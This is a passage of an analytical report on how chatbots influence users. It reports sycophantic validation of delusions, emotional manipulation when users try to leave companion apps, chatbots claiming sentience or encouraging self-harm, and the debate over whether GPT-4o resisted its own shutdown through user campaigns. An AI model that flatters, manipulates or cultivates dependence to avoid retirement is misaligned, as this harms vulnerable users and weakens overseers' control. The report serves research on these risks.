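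In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how flattery affects a person's view of a quarrel. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models, on average, told the writer they were not in the wrong 51% of the time.

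In the more realistic of their two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed it either to treat the person's conduct as justified or to treat it as unjustified. These are the differences between the two groups:

| Outcome | Sycophantic minus critical version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.04 points | 25% higher |
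| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.49 points | 10% lower |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 points | 8% higher |
| Trust in its moral character | +0.45 points | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 points | 13% higher |

The trust questions used a scale from 0 to 7 and the others a scale from 1 to 7. The percentages are relative differences between the two groups' average scores, not percentage points or shares of people. The study measured what people said they were willing to do and did not check whether they did it.

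The results are harder to interpret because the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which few advisers would do by default. Some of the gap may come from people who accepted its criticism, and some of the extra trust in the sycophantic chatbot may reflect annoyance at being scolded by the critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment on 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's side less. Blame and willingness to apologise are different, so the studies don't contradict each other, but Cheng and colleagues' figures probably overstate the effect of flattery compared with a balanced answer.

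The study's finding about trust is a stronger reason to worry about subversion through conversation. Participants were as likely to call the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair as the critical one. People can discount flattery when they recognize it, but these participants took it for an outside opinion. They came away more sure of themselves, and they trusted their chatbot more than users of the critical chatbot trusted theirs.

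### Heavier use

None of these trials shows directly that warmth or flattery brings people back, because Kirk's and Ibrahim's participants were on a schedule and Cheng's reported only an intention to return. In OpenAI's own test, users who received HH were more likely to come back each day, which is better evidence.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab provides a little evidence about how much people choose to use a chatbot. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so most used it for about as long as they were asked to, though the heaviest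 user averaged almost 28 minutes.

People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the study's best-known result, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide how much each person used ChatGPT. A woman whose marriage was breaking up, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to it more without either causing the other. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so changes in the average participant might be due to the season.

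In the randomised comparisons, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to rely on ChatGPT for decisions and problem-solving, which has little to do with affection. A misaligned system could make at least as much use of this reliance as of emotional attachment, since it could influence a manager who no longer checks its recommendations even if the manager feels no fondness for it.

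Dependence is also hard to measure. The scales cover signs such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, but *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' accounts of their own dependence did not match some of these measures, particularly those based on time spent.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 981 people, examines whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. It reports that after a month of conversations on personal topics, preference for an AI had risen by 11.6% and preference for a human had fallen by 10.3%. The changes were 9.5% and 5.4% among people who chose their own topics, and negligible among those given impersonal topics. The personal-topic group shifted most towards confiding in an AI, even though it scored lower on emotional dependence than the free-choice group.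 People can therefore come to prefer confiding in an AI without feeling distressed when it is unavailable.

Much less exposure can shift that preference, at least briefly. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi's team asked people to describe a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then ignored the choice and assigned each person a partner at random for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human. The human partners were untrained strangers recruited online, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could displace a good friend, but it does suggest how the habit starts. Someone who asks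 a chatbot for help with a tense email may mention why it is tense, get a kind reply, and bring it the next problem too.

### Chatbots that discourage people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, have an obvious commercial reason to hold on to their users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six of them do when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then announced that it was leaving, 200 times on each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation:

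| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

In the most common kind of reply, the chatbot told users they were leaving too soon. In others, it claimed it would suffer without them, hinted at something they would miss, or described physically holding them back. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to a social purpose), which shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies. The study could not tell whether the other companies designed these replies, produced them by training for engagement, or got them from models imitating clingy characters in fiction. A company that rewarded longer sessions might produce them unintentionally, just as Meta unintentionally made its chatbot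 say goodbye early.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people who had each spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. After an ordinary goodbye from the chatbot, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement amounts to a few messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. The participants knew they were in a study. Among those whose later messages the researchers examined, three-quarters had repeated that they meant to leave.

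Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages under any of the tactics, so this is a small, immediate case of people continuing something they do not especially like. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished remark. Anger explained some of the effect of the pushier replies, as people wrote back to complain. Many others answered out of politeness, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

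In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and said how they would react. Threats and neediness made them more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The unfinished remark did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The tactic that held people longest was therefore among the least likely to drive them away, much as the subtle sales chatbot influenced readers without making many of them suspicious. A company that tested farewells for engagement and watched for complaints would tend to keep the unfinished remark and drop the threats, so its app would manipulate users more effectively while offending fewer of them.

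### What attachment would give a misaligned system

The trials suggest that a chatbot people return to would have a fair amount of their trust, and it would also learn a great deal about them. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100, averaged over every version of the chatbot. Warm versions raised the rating by only 2.5 points, so people would probably tell even a cold chatbot a lot that they normally keep private. It is less clear what a system could do with this information. Personal details added little to persuasion in single conversations, and memory of past chats had almost no effect on attachment in the month-long trial. Such details might be more useful for blackmail, or for identifying the few users who control something valuable, but these studies tested neither.

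None of these studies gave a chatbot a hidden aim and several weeks to pursue it. The experiments on attachment did not test persuasion, and the large experiments on persuasion lasted a single conversation, so they don't establish whether an attached user is easier to persuade. People with the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did report stronger intentions to act on its advice, but it mostly advised them to do what they already had in mind. Somebody who values a chatbot because it always agrees might trust it less the first time it pushed in another direction.

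Some evidence also suggests that people keep judging the advice itself. *Tailored to you* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that people report following an AI's personal advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but that they seldom adopted moral advice when the reasons for it were bad. This would not protect them from a system that could give plausible reasons for its advice.

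The closest thing to a test of steering over time is *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), in which a chatbot coached people to exercise more over six weeks. Step counts tended to improve more with an empathetic version, though eighteen participants dropped out before the end. Participants had signed up to be coached, so they already wanted to exercise more. The study is therefore only weak evidence that a chatbot could get people to do something they don't already want to do, such as approve a payment or hand over a password.

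Researchers could test whether attachment makes people easier to steer by having one group chat with a friendly chatbot for a month while another group has no contact with it. The chatbot would then try to persuade both groups to make the same choice, one they didn't want to make. If the first group gave in more often, attachment would have made the chatbot more persuasive. The choice would have to be harmless, and the researchers would have to tell all the participants about the experiment afterwards.

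Repeated conversations did shift one belief that nobody had asked the chatbot to argue for. After four weeks, people who had used Kirk and colleagues' warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined than users of the cold ones to believe that AI systems are conscious and have feelings. They also placed their chatbot 14.5 points further from "tool" and towards "friend", though most still thought of it as a tool. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the belief that AI systems are conscious. Unlike the effects of sycophancy, these shifts were all towards taking the chatbot's side more seriously, as some of GPT-4o's users later did in public.

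## False beliefs and regretted actions in everyday chatbot use

In the experiments, researchers chose the subject and usually told the chatbot how to behave. In ordinary use, people bring their own problems, and nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use through about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, also led Anthropic's 2023 paper on sycophancy.

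### What Anthropic measured

The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. They illustrate them with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- Distorted belief: the chatbot leaves her thinking that the forest is poor scrubland, when endangered species live there.
- Distorted value judgement: under pressure from the chatbot, she ranks jobs above wildlife, although that isn't what she cares about most.
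- Distorted action: she asks the chatbot to write her public comment and submits one that does not express her view.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly lead to it. They rated the potential for distorted belief as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user who described acting on a false belief or regretted following the chatbot's advice.

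A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, which let the researchers describe common patterns without quoting private chats.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for risk factors such as emotional attachment. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose standard, because each scale has only four levels.

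Fifty conversations are also too few to test how well Opus identifies rare cases. It rated about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those it read, as having severe potential for distorted belief. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in every 200 conversations, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. In a separate test, the first model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations it should have passed on. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture, not as precise rates.

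### How often it happened

| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in the sample | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted belief | 0.076% | about 1,140 | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | about 720 | 48,000 |
| Signs of a distorted action | 0.018% | about 270 | 18,000 |

The last column follows the researchers' scale calculation, in which 0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day. The 100 million daily conversations are an assumption about a hypothetical chatbot, not any company's count. The researchers call this assumption conservative because ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. But the calculation also assumes that other chatbots have the same rate as Claude, and the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies. It also counts conversations rather than people, so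 someone who starts a new conversation about the same conspiracy every night is counted each time.

The researchers looked for signs of adopted beliefs in conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so dividing 0.048% by 0.076% doesn't show that most of the severe cases led to adopted beliefs. They think 0.048% is probably too low, because many people who act on a chatbot's advice never come back to say so. That is reasonable, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this part of the method.

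Some of these users acted on their new beliefs by sending confrontational messages, cancelling subscriptions, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most still held the belief at the end of the conversation. The distorted actions typically involved sending a partner, an ex or a relative messages that Claude had drafted. Afterwards, people wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people also regret messages they wrote without help, and the study cannot show whether Claude's were worse.

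These conversations are evidence for the fourth condition, that people act on what a chatbot tells them. They involve more serious decisions than the experiments did. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion. Software development made up around 40% of use, but under 1% of those conversations had the same potential.

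### Users bring the belief and the chatbot confirms it

Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, such as a confident percentage for something nobody could know. It seldom made up a false story and persuaded someone of it. In a typical case, a user suspected that colleagues or the police were watching him and asked whether he was crazy. Claude treated a technical glitch or a coincidence as proof, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED" in capitals. The user took this as independent support and came back with a larger theory, which Claude also confirmed. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

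Conversations about values and actions were usually steadier. People repeatedly asked whether a partner was "toxic" or what to text next, and Claude answered each time.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had taken a distorted action.

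This difference probably arises because people can give low ratings only for harm they notice. A man whose ex has blocked him over a message Claude wrote knows something went wrong, but a man who now believes his neighbours are spies thinks Claude has helped him. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage Claude from writing messages that users regret sending, but encourage it to support false beliefs.

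The ratings are imperfect evidence. Each covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more sceptical Claude. People who look for validation may also give a thumbs-up more readily. The researchers separately tested one of Anthropic's own preference models on invented prompts. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of up to 32 did not make distorting answers much more or less common. The model does not seem to share much of the users' bias, but it does not correct it either.

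Validation strengthens users' own beliefs, making one user surer that his family is plotting against him and another surer that she is a prophet. This differs from a model planting a belief of its own, which could push many people the same way.

Distorted actions are a partial exception. In these cases the user supplies the problem, but the chatbot supplies the words or the plan, and some people in the sample returned for instructions at each step. Nothing suggests that Claude was pursuing an aim in these conversations. But a system with an aim would not need to persuade such people, because they were already doing what the chatbot told them.

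### Crises and lawsuits

The best-known cases of harm involve ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died that April, and after his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

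A newspaper's count cannot give a rate, because reporters hear about the worst cases, mostly from people who already blame the chatbot, and never hear about many others. OpenAI has the data to estimate a rate. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

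The first figure is close to Anthropic's 0.076% only by coincidence, because OpenAI counted users with symptoms and Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. OpenAI's figure also includes symptoms from any cause. People with psychosis or mania use chatbots like everyone else, so the figure would be well above zero even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. The estimate also doesn't show what the rate was in the spring, when GG was the default. Mental health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

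In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of causing dependency, delusions and suicides. More followed in 2026, including one by a mother whose daughter had confided in ChatGPT on the night of her suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states did the same on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent, a claim about the company's intentions rather than any aim of the model.

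KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that the families' private lawsuits have not yet settled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### What the chat logs contain

A few of the people affected have given researchers their complete logs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, many of whom they found through a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They described 28 behaviours and had Google's Gemini model check every message for each one.

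More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand or even cosmic importance to the user or his ideas. One chatbot told a user that he had described the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

The chatbots also responded erratically when users talked about self-harm or violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

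The delusions varied, but all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in 18 of the logs it claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. It was more likely to do so after a user had expressed romantic interest. Conversations continued for more than 50% longer after such claims, although this may be because the users were already absorbed. Many users feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and one pasted a ritual message into new conversations to bring back its personality. As with the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the views of separate users shifted in the chatbot's favour.

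Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no delusions, and they had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. Their study therefore describes these conversations but can't show why they went wrong. Gemini's labels were only moderately reliable: they agreed with most of the human raters 78% of the time.

A second study of the same kind of data asks who was influencing whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, labelled each of 390,447 messages from 19 people according to whether it endorsed a delusion. They then built a statistical model in which every such message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, by an amount that fades with each turn. The model estimates this influence separately for four routes:

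| Route | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message | Turns for one message's influence to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User to his own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| User to chatbot | × 1.3 | 0.5 |

Of all the effects measured, the effect of a user's delusional message on the chatbot was the largest at first, but it faded so fast that it was the smallest on average. The biggest factor in keeping the delusion going was the chatbot's tendency to keep endorsing an idea it had already endorsed. Each endorsement also made the user somewhat more likely to return to the idea. If this is right, training a chatbot to flatter less would solve only part of the problem, because it would also need to be able to retract what it had already said.

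Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot only echoed users without influencing them, and it matched the logs much less well. This is evidence of influence in both directions, but it depends on which messages came first. For example, a man who is sleeping less each night and becoming manic might hint at a delusion, see the chatbot put it into words, and state it outright an hour later, as he would have done anyway. Because the chatbot's message came first and helps to predict his, the model would show an influence that didn't exist.

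The labelling could add to this error. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have led it to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional. The researchers say that their method cannot prove cause, and that it would be unethical to test for it by deliberately drawing people into delusions.

Newer chatbots still show the behaviours that researchers associate with delusional spirals. *DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported such spirals and had current chatbots write the next reply. Each chatbot continued the same conversations, so differences between them must come from the chatbots and not from who uses them. The test cannot show how the people would have responded to the new replies.

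### Whether they would have found validation anyway

The main objection to blaming chatbots is that people on the edge of psychosis find confirmation wherever they look. In 1919 a psychiatrist described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients believed that the radio and television were sending them personal messages. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that chatbots continue this pattern. On this view, chatbots don't cause the illness recorded in chat logs, because a person who was becoming ill would otherwise have found proof in song lyrics or number plates.

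Clinical reports show how hard it is to tell:

- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began to spend most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. But she also had a fever, cold symptoms and total insomnia, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.
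- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose mania came from drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but they regard it as a contributing factor and not the main cause.

In the first case, the illness clearly began before the heavy use, and each of the other two had another possible explanation. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review published in June 2026, found no reported case that established that a chatbot had caused a delusion. It leaves open whether chatbots trigger delusions, amplify them or merely become part of them.

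The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is weak, but it is more likely than not that they make some existing delusions firmer or more elaborate. Unlike a song on the radio, a chatbot can answer a person's questions, explain away his doubts at any hour and suggest whom to warn. It can also keep this up for hundreds of hours, which few friends would do. Cheng and colleagues' experiment showed a milder version of this effect in personal conflicts, although these are very different from psychosis.

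Harm may require both a vulnerable user and a chatbot that validates them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing risks combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts. If so, showing that the people harmed were already vulnerable would not rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause.

The objection that the users were already vulnerable matters less for subversion than it does in court, because a misaligned AI would only have to find such people to influence them. In Anthropic's sample, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user.

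OpenAI's A/B test of HH against GG may already have produced some of the data needed to tell whether a model causes crises or vulnerable people use it more. If OpenAI assigned users at random, the two groups were equally vulnerable at the start, and any later difference in crises would be due to the model. If HH raised the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.10%, a comparison of about 150,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Each group would have been only 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time.

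Even then, the test may have been too short for delusions to develop, and a friendlier model might lead people to reveal more symptoms without making them sicker. Hospital records would avoid the second problem, if users agreed to let researchers link those records to their chatbot accounts.

Shah and Morrin call for studies that follow whole populations over time. If chatbots cause new illness, more people should develop psychosis for the first time as heavy use spreads, especially in the groups that use the most validating models. If chatbots only give delusions a new subject, more patients will have delusions about sentient AI and fewer about radio signals, but the number of new cases will stay about the same.

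## The campaign to keep GPT-4o, and whether the model sought it

Many of the users in the delusional chat logs feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot. OpenAI came close to doing that on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model and removed GPT-4o for most users without advance notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

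Protests began within hours, mostly on Reddit and under the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) mentions a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI restored the model for paying users. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said afterwards that the users' "level of passion" had "recalibrated" him "a bit", according to *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* (Al-Sibai).

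After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Turley confirmed in late September that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who had paid to keep GPT-4o for those conversations were furious.

### The retirement and the second campaign

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It added that newer models now met those needs and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

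*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) took that percentage to mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number was above 800,000. The figure understates how many people would have liked to use the model, because free users could not select it. Even so, GPT-4o's remaining users were a tiny share of ChatGPT's.

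They were also loud. When Altman appeared live on the podcast TBPN a week before the retirement, a host said the chat was getting thousands of messages about GPT-4o. According to Wu, posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, above the previous August's high. Some users also tried to train replacements on GPT-4o's answers.

This time OpenAI did not give way, and it retired the model on the planned date. Business and education customers could still use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page. Developers could still reach several older versions through the API, which lets them run OpenAI's models in their own software.

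The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). On 7 October a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that people could run it themselves. He did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared his request to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. A week later OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027.

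### What the campaigners wrote

Two studies have examined the posts. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, during the first campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some people had named their chatbot and thought the name belonged only to GPT-4o: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

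Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also talked about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the most forceful language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Lai suggests that being made to switch turned private disappointment into political protest. The numbers are small and show only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together, but the explanation is plausible because people often resent losing an option, even one they rarely used.

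Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts made in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posts could have two reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Of those that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to the model.

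These views come from people who post a lot. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each, and most of GPT-4o's daily users never used the hashtag, even on the lowest estimate of how many there were. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts. The check on its labels is unfinished. So far, one person has relabelled 200 posts, and only for the reasons stated in them.

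The simple explanation of the campaign is that people missed being flattered, though some of them would deny it. The campaign site *Keep4o* condemns the March 2025 update, saying it made the model "intensely sycophantic", and links the update to Adam Raine's death. But that update, GG, was still the default when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so the campaigners were defending a model whose flattery they had denounced. They may have stopped noticing the flattery, or valued other things about the model enough to put up with it.

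### Whether GPT-4o resisted shutdown

By early October 2025, the campaign had become a test case on LessWrong, a forum for people who worry about advanced AI. In *abramdemski's shortform*, Abram Demski repeated a rumour that someone in an important position had developed psychosis involving an AI and had kept the job. He then argued that GPT-4o could rewrite ordinary people's priorities. He wrote that it had "resisted shutdown" in real life because its "brainwashed minions" got it back online.

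A reader asked him to separate two claims. The first was that GPT-4o had tried to stay in service, and had worked towards that across many conversations. The second was that OpenAI had trained a sycophantic model, people liked it, and they protested when OpenAI withdrew it. In this report's terms, the first would be goal-directed influence and the second unplanned influence. The reader believed the second claim, and warned that if people confused the two, they would lose credibility if an AI ever did the first.

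Demski accepted the distinction and supposed that the second account was mostly right, but maintained that the capacity had been demonstrated. A later system might use it deliberately, or might, without much planning, imitate what it had read about GPT-4o. Someone could also set out to train a chatbot to have this effect.

It is debatable how much the episode shows about a model's capacity to resist being withdrawn. Customers can get a product brought back without the product doing anything to resist its removal. In 1985 Coca-Cola restored its original recipe less than three months after replacing it, because customers complained. OpenAI had similar commercial reasons to give in. Restoring GPT-4o to subscribers was cheap, and the company had not withdrawn it as a danger. A company that believed its model was trying to escape control would have far stronger reasons to refuse. The episode does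 establish that a chatbot's users may organise on its behalf and that their pressure can reverse a decision about whether it runs, but not that a system could bring this about when it needed to.

Unlike a soft drink, however, GPT-4o could help its defenders write their complaints, so several people in the LessWrong discussion took a position between the two claims. One argued that a sycophantic model supports whatever its user wants, so it will also encourage a user who wants to campaign for it. Another thought that GPT-4o had pushed in that direction in some conversations, for example by drafting emails to OpenAI's researchers, but not in others.

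There is a little evidence that this happened. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that he had received many pleas to bring GPT-4o back, and that a lot of them were "clearly written by 4o". CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes him as finding this "a bit hair raising". One LessWrong commenter went further, claiming that GPT-4o had "orchestrated" the campaign and citing its writing style and the campaign's general "vibe". Another reader had asked the commenter for examples, but the commenter had only suggested places to look.

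Even if GPT-4o wrote many of the messages, that would not show that the campaign was its idea. Another commenter suggested that upset users may have asked GPT-4o how to save it because they usually went to it for advice. They would also have asked it for help with a complaint to their landlord. The same commenter objected to the assumption that anyone who wanted the model back must have been taken in by it, since some may have lost something useful to them.

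The timing also counts against the idea that GPT-4o orchestrated the August protest. Most users lost access to it in ChatGPT when the protest began and got it back only after the protest succeeded. GPT-4o could have prepared people in earlier conversations, and it remained available through the API, but it could not direct most of its supporters from day to day. During the second campaign, subscribers could use it throughout the two-week notice period, and that campaign failed.

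### Selection without a plan

One reply to Demski raised the possibility that models could be selected for resisting shutdown whether or not they tried to. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a similar idea appears as a "loyalty loop": people use a model more because it pleases them, and then defend it because they use it. The full argument has four steps:

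1. Models differ in how attached people become to them, because developers train them differently.
2. When a company tries to remove a model, the people attached to it protest, and the company sometimes relents.
3. Models that people defend therefore stay in service longer than the rest.
4. Developers pass the trait on, by copying what users liked about an old model or training a new one on its answers.

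Suppose a company releases ten models a year, two of which inspire devotion, and an ordinary model stays in service for a year. If protests keep those two in service for an extra six months, there will be eight ordinary models and three well-loved ones in service at any time. The well-loved share is then 27%, although only 20% of releases inspire devotion. Without the fourth step, the share would stay at 27%. With it, more of the next ten releases would inspire devotion and the share would keep rising, even if none of the models wanted anything.

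The GPT-4o case partly supports the second and third steps. Wu calculates that the model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days and was in the service for 641 days in total, so the first campaign kept it there about six months longer. But its share of use had fallen to 0.1% by the end, so the extra time gave it little influence over anyone except its devoted users.

The retirement is harder to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on the same day as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, neither of which had a comparable following. In the API, the last general-purpose versions of GPT-4o will also shut down on the same day as GPT-4.1. As far as anyone can see, users' devotion did not delay GPT-4o's retirement once OpenAI had decided to retire its older models.

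Users' attachment to a model can also lead a company to retire it sooner, if the company sees that attachment as a sign of misalignment. Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", and VentureBeat reports that he regarded the campaign as evidence of the problem, because the model had shaped people's behaviour in a way that obstructed its own retirement. One case cannot show whether attachment usually delays a model's retirement or hastens it, and companies facing fewer lawsuits may decide differently.

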